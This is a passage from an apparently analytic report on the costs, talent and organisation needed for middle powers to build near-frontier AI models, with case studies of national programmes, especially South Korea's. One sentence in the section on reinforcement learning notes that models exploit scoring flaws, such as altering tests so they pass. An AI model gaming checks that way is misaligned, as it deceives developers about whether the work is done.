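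The cheapest entry in the table may be the most doubtful. If $300 million could buy a near-frontier model in 2026, several countries outside the leading two should have one. The calculation assumes that followers learn of every improvement in algorithms as soon as the leaders do, that a project needs only four times the computing power of its final training run, and that its engineers make no more mistakes than OpenAI's did. All three assumptions favour the follower, so the true price is probably several times higher, and even a larger budget might not be enough for an inexperienced team.

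### Public money in place of customers

On the table's figures, a government that wanted to stay within a year of the frontier from 2026 to 2028 would spend about $3 billion on computing in total. Many advanced economies could afford that, even if the real cost were three times as high. But if the trends continued, the yearly cost would reach $10 billion to $30 billion by 2030 and keep multiplying by 2.4 to 3.5 each year, a rate of growth that no public programme sustains for long outside a war.

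American developers have kept up with such growth because their income has grown too and investors expect it to keep growing. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single funding round in May 2026, and that private AI investment in the United States came to $285.9 billion in 2025. They think the leading companies are fragile because they spend far more than they earn. If investors lost confidence, frontier spending would slow, and followers that rely on taxes would find it easier to keep up.

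China's experience suggests that a country can follow closely behind the United States with much less AI revenue. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, yet the best Chinese models are only months behind. Some of those companies can draw on profits from other businesses, as Alibaba can from online shopping, and distillation may have saved them part of the cost. Few middle powers have a technology company as large as Alibaba.

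Unlike a grant, revenue also tends to rise when a model improves, so a successful developer can pay for a larger successor without going back to parliament. Paying users keep chips busy between training runs, which spreads the $4 billion price of a cluster over more work. A government can provide similar revenue by becoming a large customer itself. Song and colleagues advise states to combine their national demand, but mainly to get better terms from the global providers. If a ministry buys from a domestic developer instead, its staff may have to work with a model a year or two behind the one they could have rented.

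Public money could therefore pay for a near-frontier model by 2028, provided the country can get the chips and the people. It is much less likely to pay for the models after that, unless frontier costs grow more slowly or the developer finds paying customers.

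## The people and organisations a frontier model takes

The $2 billion estimate for a frontier project assumes a team as skilled as OpenAI's. Much of what such a team knows is tacit in Gilli and Gilli's sense, because engineers learn it by working on large training runs.

### What published papers leave out

A training run spreads one calculation over thousands of chips, and a single faulty chip usually stops all of them. Meta reported in its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models that a run on 16,384 chips stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. If chips fail independently, doubling the number of chips halves the time between stops. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about every half hour, while the 1,536 chips behind South Korea's A.X K1 would stop about every 33 hours. A.X K1's engineers could investigate a fault by hand, but on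 a frontier-sized cluster they would need software that finds the bad chip, replaces it and restarts the run from a saved copy within minutes.

Papers usually give the number of tokens in a training corpus, but rarely which sources the developer excluded or how much code it mixed with web pages, so a newcomer has to guess. Reinforcement learning requires similar guesses. It needs "environments", which are practice tasks with an automatic way to score the result, and models exploit flaws in the scoring. If a coding task only checks whether the tests pass, a model may learn to alter the tests. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, adds that the leading companies can buy the best environments under exclusive contracts. A newcomer that knew all their methods would still lack some of the environments they train on.

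The hardest skill to copy may be choosing which experiments to scale up. Suppose a laboratory tests two changes to its algorithm at a thousandth of full size. Change A cuts the computing needed for a given result by 30 percent, and change B cuts it by 10 percent. But with each tenfold increase in size, A's saving shrinks by ten percentage points and B's grows by ten. At full size, A saves nothing and B saves 40 percent. A test at a tenth of full size would have shown that B was better, but it would have cost a hundred times as much. Researchers who can guess which small results will hold up spare their employer many of these larger tests.

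Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that experiments take most of the computing budget at AI companies. This is true even of MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies that could in principle copy what the leaders have already discovered.

Still, AI developers work out each other's methods much faster than aircraft makers do. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months and with little public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories followed within months, some with several times less computing power. But Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for having ten times less computing power. The leaders also copy the followers, and even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with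 it.

### Where the researchers are

Nobody publishes a count of people who have worked on a frontier training run. The usual substitute is a count of authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which covers more than 10,000 authors from the 2025 conference, finds that 41 percent work in China and 34 percent in the United States. In 2022, 27 percent worked in China and 46 percent in the United States. China's lead is larger for first degrees, which 57 percent of the 2025 authors earned in China and 13 percent in the United States.

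That leaves 25 percent working in all other countries, which is more than those countries' 18 percent share of AI computing power. South Korea looks strongest among them. It keeps 77 percent of the researchers it educates, second only to the United States at 89 percent, and its university KAIST ranks third in the world for producing them. Europe keeps 60 percent, and both Oxford and ETH Zurich have dropped out of the top thirty institutions. *Talent in talent out*, by the European think tank interface, reports more positive results for Europe, with Germany, Finland and Switzerland all keeping more of their locally trained AI professionals over the past year. Both findings could be right, because interface's data cover the whole workforce, not just conference authors.

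NeurIPS counts probably overstate China's strength in AI research. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion, while America's best researchers increasingly work at companies that keep their results secret. Google was the top institution in 2022 and Peking University in 2025, but Google publishing less may explain part of that change.

*Research and Development*, a summary from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that far fewer AI researchers and developers now move to the United States, with arrivals down 89 percent from 2017 and 80 percent from a year earlier. The full chapter in HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* shows that the net flow to the United States (arrivals minus departures) fell from 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. The table compares the United States with the ten states that might plausibly train a near-frontier model. The data do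 not cover China.

| Country | Top AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Net flow, 2025 (12-month average) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | +26.0 |
| India | 50,460 | −16.9 |
| Germany | 48,520 | −2.4 |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | +5.2 |
| Canada | 31,450 | −7.1 |
| France | 18,820 | +0.1 |
| Singapore | 6,610 | −2.6 |
| Japan | 6,280 | 0.0 |
| South Korea | 5,960 | −1.8 |
| Israel | 5,190 | −1.9 |
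| United Arab Emirates | 3,090 | +2.6 |

These flows are tiny compared with the number of people already in each country. If the averages are monthly, India loses about 200 people a year out of 50,000. The totals are also a poor guide to which countries can train a model. Germany has eight times as many of these people as South Korea, yet South Korea came third in Microsoft's 2025 ranking of national models and Germany did not appear in it.

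Most researchers who have already moved to the United States stay. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had gone to Chinese ones. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and in 2023 founded Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models. A country that wants a frontier laboratory may gain more from attracting one researcher like him than from attracting many average ones.

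Governments are trying to influence these moves. According to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers large grants, while the Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreigners. That should help countries such as Canada and France, though the table shows little sign of it so far.

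Higher pay, however, draws researchers to American companies. Epoch AI estimates that a junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. A state could afford to match them, since 200 researchers at $350,000 each would cost $70 million a year, or 3.5 percent of a $2 billion computing budget.

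A realistic estimate is that a frontier model takes about 200 people. DeepSeek's papers on its V3 and R1 models each list roughly that many contributors, and The Economist counted 483 for GPT-5. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 names more than 3,000, but Google credits people very generously. Mistral's first paper, in 2023, had 18 authors. Teams have grown since GPT-3, which had a core team of 25.

### Four companies that caught up

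Several companies have come close to the frontier from a standing start or after a failure, with very different resources.

| Company | Start | Result | Months taken | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (France) | April 2023 | Mistral Large 2, July 2024: 3.5 months behind on Epoch's index | 15 | About €1.1 billion raised by then |
| DeepSeek (China) | July 2023 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025: about one month behind on Epoch's index | 18 | 2,048 chips for the base model's final run |
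| xAI (United States) | July 2023 | Grok 3, February 2025: first in public voting between chatbots | 19 | About $12 billion raised in 2024; 100,000 chips at first |
| Meta's new laboratory (United States) | June 2025 | Muse Spark 1.3, September 2026: third on Artificial Analysis's index | 14 | About $72 billion of company-wide capital spending in 2025 |

Elon Musk's company xAI is the strongest evidence that money can produce a frontier model. It installed 100,000 Nvidia chips at a site in Memphis in 122 days, and released Grok 3 five months after the cluster was finished. Epoch AI suspects that Grok 3 and its successor needed more computing than better-designed models of the same ability would have. If so, money may have made up for some weakness in method. But it did not replace experience, since Musk's co-founders came from DeepMind, OpenAI, Google and similar organisations.

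Mistral had much less money and started with three founders, two from Meta and one from DeepMind. They raised €105 million within weeks, before they had a product, because investors were paying for what the three already knew. That was enough to get Mistral within a few months of the frontier in 2024, but not to keep it there. By April 2026 its lag had grown to 16.3 months, even though it had raised far more money.

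DeepSeek suggests that know-how can spread without people carrying it. Hsiao (2026), in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*, reports a study from Stanford and the Hoover Institution finding that China now produces frontier-model researchers who never trained, worked or published abroad. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations to train, compared with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's o1. But DeepSeek had more experience than its founding date suggests. It grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, that had been running its own cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia chips since 2021, so some of its engineers had years of practice. Distillation may also have helped.

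Meta had more money and chips than any of them and still failed in April 2025. A specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model came second on a site where people vote between two anonymous chatbots, but the version Meta released came 32nd. That summer Meta paid $14.3 billion for nearly half of the data company Scale AI, put Scale's chief executive in charge of a new laboratory and hired researchers from its rivals at very high salaries. The laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark*. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026), by September only two models, both Anthropic's, scored higher than version 1.3 on the index, though the variant that earned this score was open only to Meta's partners.

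Meta's next model may be further from the frontier than its first results implied. Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, reported in October that Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis index, two points below the leader. Two weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) released a new version of the index that relies mostly on private tests. The leader scored 58, Anthropic and OpenAI models took the top five places, and a Google model came next at 50. Muse Wonder Full therefore scored 50 at most, at least eight points behind the leader. Even so, Meta rebuilt its laboratory and became competitive again in little over a year. The old organisation had produced a poor model with the same chips and much the same budget, which is good evidence that organisation matters separately from money.

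All four took between 14 and 19 months, but a finance minister should not expect the same without looking at the companies that failed. Aleph Alpha, a German company that announced a funding round of over $500 million in 2023, gave up competing on large general models the next year, and *Against Comparative Advantage* notes that Canada's Cohere has since bought it. The three start-ups that succeeded also entered in 2023, when a frontier model cost far less. Only Meta succeeded at recent prices, and no middle power's AI programme has a budget close to Meta's.

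### Whether a government can build such an organisation

*Against Comparative Advantage* offers an encouraging precedent from steel. In 1969 the World Bank advised against a South Korean steel mill, arguing that the country had no comparative advantage in steel. By 1981 the Bank was calling the resulting company, POSCO, the world's most efficient steel producer. But Japanese steelmakers had given POSCO engineering help and training, which no frontier AI company has offered a foreign competitor. POSCO also had twelve years to develop in an industry that changed slowly. The essay recommends state-backed laboratories only as a fallback behind the frontier, and its author's former taskforce decided that a British national model, "BritGPT", would be a poor use of public money.

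Governments struggle to match industry pay mostly because of their own pay rules. Even Britain's AI Security Institute, which has more freedom than most public bodies, has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000, roughly half of what a junior researcher earns at OpenAI. A government can avoid its own pay scales by funding a private company, but it then gives up some control.

Procurement rules cause delays. A nine-month tender for chips uses up three quarters of the lag a country can have and still count as near-frontier. Governments can waive these rules, as Britain did in 2022 for its research agency ARIA, but this is harder for a purchase of several billion dollars than for small grants.

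Ministers also like to divide money among several teams, which looks fair and protects against backing the wrong one. But if computing needs halve every eight months, a team with a quarter of the budget reaches any fixed level of capability 8 × log₂(4) = 16 months later than a team with all of it. A contest that drops the weaker teams early, as South Korea's does, avoids much of this delay, provided the early rounds use little of the budget and small models are enough to identify the best team.

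Political goals can do more damage than any of these rules. A minister may want the model to run on domestic chips, create jobs in a particular region or excel in the national language. These goals may be worthwhile, but each takes computing power and attention away from general capability. Governments also find it harder than companies to admit failure. Meta replaced the leadership of its AI work within three months of Llama 4, but a ministry that did the same would have to account to parliament for the money the first team had spent.

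### When AI does the research

AI agents could make much of this expertise less scarce. Newcomers can already rent agents that write training code, search logs for the cause of a crash and run experiments overnight. In a test that METR published in late 2024, agents scored four times as high as human experts on machine-learning research problems when both had two hours, but half as high when both had 32 hours. Models have since become much better at long tasks. If prices keep falling as fast as Roodman found, today's best research agents will soon be cheap for everyone.

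Epoch AI expects the leaders to gain more, because they can run more copies of the best models. Suppose that Anthropic and the hypothetical country with $250 million a year each spent a tenth of their computing budget on research agents. Anthropic currently spends about $40 billion a year on computing, so it would spend $4 billion on agents to the country's $25 million, or 160 times as much. By comparison, the 483 contributors to GPT-5 outnumber a national team of 100 by less than five to one. Replacing people with agents would therefore put the follower much further behind. Diminishing returns would reduce the effect. If research output grew with the square root of effort, the follower's disadvantage would rise from about two to one to about 13 to one.

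Agents also don't remove the need for experiments, which use most of the computing. An inexperienced team with excellent agents would not have enough chips to test all the ideas worth testing.

Cheap agents would probably help every country reach a fixed level of capability sooner, especially countries with money but few experts, such as the United Arab Emirates. But they would probably make it harder to be near the frontier, because the frontier itself would move faster. The effect also depends on access to the models. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models to build competing ones, and the US order of June 2026 showed how quickly foreigners can lose access altogether. The leaders also use new models before anyone else, as Anthropic's staff did with Claude Mythos Preview. If that private lead grew longer, followers would have to do their research with older assistants than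 their rivals use.

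## What national programmes have built so far

Most government AI projects outside the United States and China provide computing power, and only about one in nine trains a model from scratch. The fullest record of these projects, an index kept by CNAS, lists 184 in 67 countries, whereas in 2023 only 16 governments had any. Of the projects in the index, 59 percent build infrastructure such as data centres, 32 percent build or adapt models, and 9 percent assemble data. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that 40 percent of the countries back a single project, while ten countries account for nearly 40 percent of all projects.

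CNAS gives two figures for the share of model projects that train from scratch. The index lists 21 out of about 63, or a third, but the August article puts the share at about 40 percent, which would be about 25 projects. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by index co-author Pablo Chavez in the newsletter consensusdrift, reports that there were 50 model projects in January 2026. Of these, 17 trained only from scratch, and four did so and also built on existing models. The index's figure may be out of date, since these earlier counts also add up to 21.

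These models are small. About two thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while China's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, forty times that number. The other projects adapt somebody else's model, and three fifths of the foreign models they use are American. Llama is the most used, and Mistral's models and Google's Gemma tie for second place. Chinese models were almost absent before 2025 but now appear in six countries. Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates have used Alibaba's Qwen, and the Chinese company 01.AI helped Kazakhstan build its national model.

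### What the count includes and misses

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) counts a project if it meets three conditions. A government must back it with both a formal document, such as a contract or published strategy, and something of value, such as money or computing time. The project must aim to serve a national interest. It must also involve spending of at least $250,000 for a model or dataset, or $2 million for infrastructure. These minimums are low enough that a cheap fine-tune of Llama counts as one project, just as South Korea's A.X K1 does.

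CNAS does not count private companies without state backing, or ordinary government purchases of AI services. Mistral has come closer to the frontier than almost any other company outside the United States and China, but CNAS counts its work only when a government pays for a project that uses its models or machines. CNAS also counts projects that governments have announced but may never build. The number of projects can therefore both understate and overstate progress towards the frontier.

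The spending figures combine money that governments have spent with money they have only said they intend to spend. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two thirds of the disclosed total. Outside the ten largest spenders, a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars, while a single frontier project needs about $2 billion of computing.

Regions rank differently by number of state-backed AI supercomputers than by spending. Stanford HAI finds 44 of these machines in Europe and Central Asia and only three in the Middle East and North Africa, yet the Middle East and East Asia together account for more than 80 percent of disclosed spending. Many of the European machines are modest. One French entry in the CNAS index is a €25 million supercomputer extension with 112 AMD chips.

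The table lists a leading model from each of seven countries. Some of these models are more than a year old, and newer ones may have overtaken them.

| Country | Model | Date | Trained from scratch? | What remains foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Motif 3 | August 2026 | Yes | Chips |
| France | Mistral Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | Yes | Chips, much of the investment |
| United Arab Emirates | K2-Think | September 2025 | No, it builds on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 | Base model, chips, cloud operator |
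| Japan | LLM-jp-3 172B | December 2024 | Yes | Chips |
| India | Sarvam 105B | February 2026 | Yes | Chips |
| Canada | Command A | March 2025 | Yes | Chips, operator of the state-funded data centre |
| Switzerland | Apertus | September 2025 | Yes | Chips |

### South Korea's elimination contest

South Korea has gone further than any other middle power in funding large models. In 2025 its Ministry of Science and ICT launched a contest in which teams of companies each had to build their own model. The original target was about 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

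In January 2026 the ministry dropped two of the five original teams, NC AI and Naver Cloud. Naver's removal was surprising because it had built a model the size of GPT-3 in 2021. The newspaper column *독파모 2차 평가를 보고...남은 과제는* (이, 2026) connects Naver's exit with a dispute over which entrants had really trained their models from scratch. The ministry then admitted a start-up, Motif Technologies, to fill a vacant place.

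In August the four remaining teams submitted new models, and the ministry marked them out of 100. 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*, gives the best score in each part:

| Part of the evaluation | Points available | Best team | Best score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index | 25 | Motif | 11.9 | 9.48 |
| Korean benchmark (mathematics, Korean, safety and others) | 15 | SK Telecom | 13.4 | 13.05 |
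| Ten outside experts | 35 | LG AI Research | 29.5 | 28.75 |
| 49 heads of AI start-ups | 15 | SK Telecom | 11.6 | 10.53 |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | LG AI Research | 7.6 | 7.03 |

The ministry kept LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, although Upstage did not come first in any category, and dropped Motif. Motif 3 had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 31 for LG's K-EXAONE 2.0. The ministry had ranked Motif 3 tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). But the index was worth only a quarter of the marks, so Motif's 16-point lead over LG became about four points out of 100. The ministry said Motif did worse on the usability and wide applicability of its model.

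Some critics suspected that Motif had tuned its model to the test, but this did not affect the result. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis about the suspicion, and the firm found no sign of systematic memorisation, according to *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"* (안, 2026).

General capability determines whether a country is near the frontier, and the ministry eliminated the team that did best on the contest's only international measure of it. The decision is still defensible if the aim is a model that Korean companies and ministries will use. SK Telecom already runs AI services for large numbers of customers, and Upstage had built its model into Daum, a Korean web portal. The column makes roughly this case, and points out that buyers can learn little about running costs or reliability under load from a high benchmark score.

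The models have grown quickly. SK Telecom's A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters, up from 519 billion in A.X K1, according to 안 and 서 (2026) in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*. LG's co-director of AI research told them that small models could not close the gap with the global leaders. LG had therefore made its model much larger and accepted slower improvement for a while.

The state has not supplied enough chips to match these ambitions. It gave each team about 768 Nvidia B200 chips in the first half of 2026 and about 1,000 in the second. Officials value the second batch at 40 billion won per team, or about $30 million, for six months. At that rate, each team receives about $60 million of computing a year, roughly 3 percent of the cost of a frontier project. The companies add their own resources, as SK Telecom did when it bought the chips for A.X K1, but a telecom company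 is unlikely to be able to fund the remaining 97 percent.

### The 4.7 trillion won frontier programme

By autumn 2026 the Korean government had reached a similar conclusion. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister responsible, told reporters that a thousand chips per team could not keep a developer near the frontier, and that companies and experts agreed on the need to concentrate resources. In the same interview, he called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with American companies (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*). The target is a model almost as good as China's best. A Korean model that good would easily count as near-frontier.

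Korea plans to invest 4.7 trillion won in a frontier AI project, with 3.9 trillion for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion for training data (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). The state will take shares in return, and companies must contribute matching funds. The contest will continue alongside the project, with more emphasis on models for particular industries.

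The data budget of 800 billion won (nearly $600 million) shows how much the work has changed since A.X K1. *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* (서, 2026) reports that the money should buy about one trillion tokens of high-quality data, a tenth as much text as SK Telecom used to train A.X K1. A newcomer can gather web pages cheaply but has to pay for expert material.

South Korea's parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. It includes 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and talent to build a top-level Korean AI model (김, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*). The government planned to invite bids as soon as the budget passed and to choose the recipients around February 2027 (이, 2026, *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*). Work is due to begin in March.

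South Korea is committing almost $3.7 billion to one programme, a very large sum for a government. Stanford HAI estimates that public AI contracts across Europe came to about $3.7 billion over the twelve years to 2024. Anthropic now spends about as much on computing in a month as South Korea is committing to the programme.

A better comparison is with the cost of staying within a year of the frontier. The chips will cost about $2.9 billion, or $720 million a year if they last four years. By the earlier estimates, staying that close to the frontier costs about $710 million at the end of 2027 and $1.7 billion to $2.5 billion at the end of 2028. The state's chips would just cover the cost at the end of 2027, when the project will be less than a year old, but only 30 to 40 percent of the cost a year later.

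Private money could make up the difference. An opposition lawmaker told a parliamentary hearing that the whole project would take 16 trillion won, with 5 trillion from the state and 11 trillion from companies (서, 2026, *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*). Over four years, that is about $3 billion a year, which would be enough in 2028 if the estimates are right. But the estimates favour the follower, and if the true cost is three times as high, even the full amount would fall short. The lawmaker also asked whether the government would have to pressure companies to contribute the 11 trillion, so that money is far from certain.

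The planned cluster would still be a big step up. Suppose that each new chip does the work of five of Nvidia's older H100s and delivers 2 × 10^15 useful operations a second. In a run of 90 days, or 7.8 × 10^6 seconds, 10,000 of them would perform

10^4 × (2 × 10^15) × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 operations.

This is about 80 times the compute used to train A.X K1 and enough to cross California's legal threshold, but Kumar and Manning forecast that dozens of other models will also have crossed it by the end of 2028.

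It is less clear how the project will be organised. The ministry first meant to give the work to the two winners of the contest. It then switched from grants to shares and opened the bidding to others, because it worried that handing more than 10,000 chips to favoured companies would look like a gift. In late October it had still not decided whether to set up a new company. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University complained to Lee that the government had not defined its goal clearly enough, because the frontier will have moved by next year.

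It is also not obvious who will use the resulting models. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, conceded in a Facebook post on 30 September that many Korean workplaces still run Chinese open-weight models. Academics have urged the state to become the first customer for Korean AI. It has begun to do so with a 250 billion won service that will give the public access to chatbots based on Korean models and have capacity for ten million users a day. This should give developers some of the steady demand that grants do not provide.

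### France and the rest of Europe

France relies on one private company, Mistral, which trains its own models. Mistral was close behind the leaders for a few months in 2024, but its position had weakened by 2025. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mistral's best model that year, Magistral Medium, scored 75.3 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge and reasoning, compared with 85.1 percent for China's DeepSeek V3.1 and 88 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Mistral also charged several times as much as DeepSeek for the same amount of text.

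Mistral's low revenue helps explain why it fell behind. It took in $30 million in 2024 and was forecast to take in around $60 million in 2025, while OpenAI was earning at a rate of $10 billion a year. Investors have made up part of the difference. In September 2025 Mistral raised €1.7 billion in a round led by ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines. The round was by far its largest, but it would pay for the computing of about one frontier project at late 2026 prices.

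The company has also moved into data centres. In June 2025 it announced Mistral Compute, a cloud service that was to start with 18,000 Nvidia chips near Paris, more than ten times as many as SK Telecom used for A.X K1. The French government has promoted a €109 billion plan for AI infrastructure, which includes a very large campus near Paris. Much of that money comes from foreign investors, including the United Arab Emirates, and most of the capacity will not be Mistral's, so the plan may do little to speed up the development of a French frontier model.

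Mistral also supplies other governments. Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland have built national models on its open weights. But Chavez found no new national model built on Mistral between February 2025, when Poland announced its model, and the end of that year. New European projects, including Spain's ALIA and the EU's OpenEuroLLM, were more often training models from scratch. Most of these projects are small, so the shift has spread training experience across Europe without producing another developer comparable to Mistral.

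Negele and colleagues give a bleak assessment of Europe as a whole, putting its models 6 to 12 months behind the leaders. RAND Europe first published the assessment in December 2025, and the May 2026 version has the same content, so its figures describe 2025. In 2024, European developers produced three notable models, compared with 40 from the United States and 15 from China, if Google DeepMind counts as American. The EU hosted about 5 percent of the world's AI computing power, although this figure comes from data that cover only 10 to 20 percent of AI supercomputers.

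These shortages reinforce one another. Developers now generate much of their training data with other models, so a lack of chips also limits their data. European privacy law restricts data further, because a company cannot freely reuse data it collected for one service to train a model. EU start-ups receive 6 percent of the world's venture funding for AI, which limits how many chips they can buy or rent.

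The assessment on talent is that Europe trains good researchers but loses many of the best to American companies with more money, which fits Carnegie's figures. More funding would probably bring some of them back, so the loss of talent seems to be partly a funding problem.

The EU is relying mainly on building data centres. It plans to invest €20 billion in "gigafactories", which are very large AI data centres, and wants to triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years. American capacity may also triple between 2023 and 2027. If it does, Europe would need its planned expansion just to keep its current share. The new capacity will not produce a frontier model unless a single developer can reserve much of it.

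### The United Arab Emirates

The Emirates have the opposite problem from Mistral. They have plenty of money, and the government has spent heavily on infrastructure. Abu Dhabi's sovereign AI cloud has a budget of $3.54 billion, about the same as South Korea's whole frontier programme. It has more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, but even at a generous price per chip, these account for only a small part of the budget, so most of it must pay for other equipment and services. The American company Oracle runs the cloud, and its main purpose is to help Abu Dhabi become what Oracle calls the first "fully AI-native government" by 2027, which a government can do using models developed by others.

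The Emirates plan to add much more capacity, on American terms. Negele and colleagues describe a plan for a vast campus in Abu Dhabi and an agreement that could let the country import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year. In return, the Emirates must invest in American data centres of comparable scale and align their security standards with American ones. OpenAI has also chosen the country as a partner for its Stargate data-centre project. These chips also need American export licences, so Washington can slow the plan at any time.

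The United Arab Emirates' own models are relatively small. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute trained the Falcon series from scratch, but on Amazon's cloud. Lawfare reported in 2025 that the most recent Falcon had used about 256 Nvidia H100 chips. That is a sixth of the number SK Telecom used for A.X K1 and a tiny fraction of what the Emirates could buy.

In September 2025, an Abu Dhabi university and the technology group G42 released K2-Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The Emirati part of Stargate had been announced a few months earlier, so a close partner of the United States was running its flagship model on a Chinese base. Starting from Qwen was a sensible shortcut that let the developers concentrate on post-training, but it makes the model's ability weak evidence of what an Emirati team could achieve alone.

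### Japan, India, Canada and Switzerland

Japan is the other big spender in the CNAS index. Most of the money is for computing, including a programme that subsidises domestic cloud providers. Its National Institute of Informatics trained LLM-jp-3, a model with 172 billion parameters, from scratch and released it in December 2024. GPT-3, released four and a half years earlier, was about the same size. Chavez lists Japan among the countries that now aim to reach the frontier with models trained from scratch. Sakana AI, the best-known Japanese start-up, has instead built a system that combines other companies' models.

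India has 11 sovereign AI projects, more than any other country, and is one of the few with working programmes for computing, models and data. At a summit in Delhi in February 2026, the start-up Sarvam presented a 105-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on several thousand government-subsidised Nvidia chips. BharatGen, a public consortium, showed a smaller model called Param2. Both models are mainly for Indian languages. Many of India's best researchers work abroad, which may be why its models are weaker in general capability than its large number of engineers would suggest.

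Canada, like France, depends on one company, Cohere, which trains its models from scratch and sells them to businesses that want to keep their data on their own machines. Command A, released in March 2025, has 111 billion parameters and can run on two chips. This suits those customers, but a company trying to build the most capable model it could would not design it to run on so little hardware. The government has promised Cohere up to C$240 million for computing, in a Canadian data centre operated by the American company CoreWeave.

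Two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre trained Apertus from scratch on Nvidia chips. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which implies 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or about 6 × 10^24 operations, three times the training compute of A.X K1. Apertus is well below the frontier, but the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents and got better results than with one of Meta's Llama models.

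### Whether money or organisation held them back

None of these seven countries has yet had both money and organisational capital at frontier scale, and none has a frontier model. This fits Horowitz's theory but is a weak test of it, because most governments have never tried to reach the frontier, and CNAS finds that most consider building a competitive model from scratch unrealistic.

Lack of money better explains why France has struggled to keep up with the frontier. There is no sign that Mistral's engineers have lost the skill to train good models, but the cost of keeping up rose much faster than the company's income. Canada looks similar, although Cohere also moved away from the largest models because of the customers it chose to serve.

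The United Arab Emirates can pay $3.54 billion for a cloud, so it could have afforded to train Falcon on far more than 256 chips. It may have lacked people who could use a larger cluster well, as the theory would predict for a rich state without an experienced laboratory. Or it may have preferred to spend on data centres, which bring in rent and American goodwill whether or not anyone in Abu Dhabi can train a frontier model. Both explanations are probably true, but it is unclear from the public record how much each contributed. The same uncertainty applies to Japan's spending.

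Two Swiss universities and a computing centre completed a larger pre-training run than a giant Korean telecoms company, although they have little of the youth or single-mindedness that Horowitz associates with organisational capital. This complicates the theory and suggests that competent pre-training may now make fairly modest demands on an organisation. It is harder to do the heavy post-training that follows and then replace the model within months. Public institutions are badly suited to that work, and the Swiss ones have not been asked to do it.

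Money has been the main limit in South Korea so far. With small allocations of chips, several teams produced respectable models, and a start-up with few researchers reached the world's top ten on a respected index. The new programme eases that limit, which should make weaknesses in organisation easier to see. A few are already visible. The government's contest eliminated Naver, the company with the longest record of training large Korean models, and then Motif, the one with the best international score, though both could still bid for the frontier programme. If the state and its partners deliver the 16 trillion won on time and the resulting model is still more than a year behind at the end of 2028, lack of money will not be a good explanation.

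## Copying, open weights and rented access

National programmes build on other developers' work. K2-Think, the Emirati reasoning model, is based on Alibaba's Qwen, and even the South Korean teams that train from scratch use methods that other companies invented. This borrowing makes a country's lag shorter than its own budget would allow, but much of the borrowing depends on decisions by companies and officials in the United States and China.

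### Methods and people

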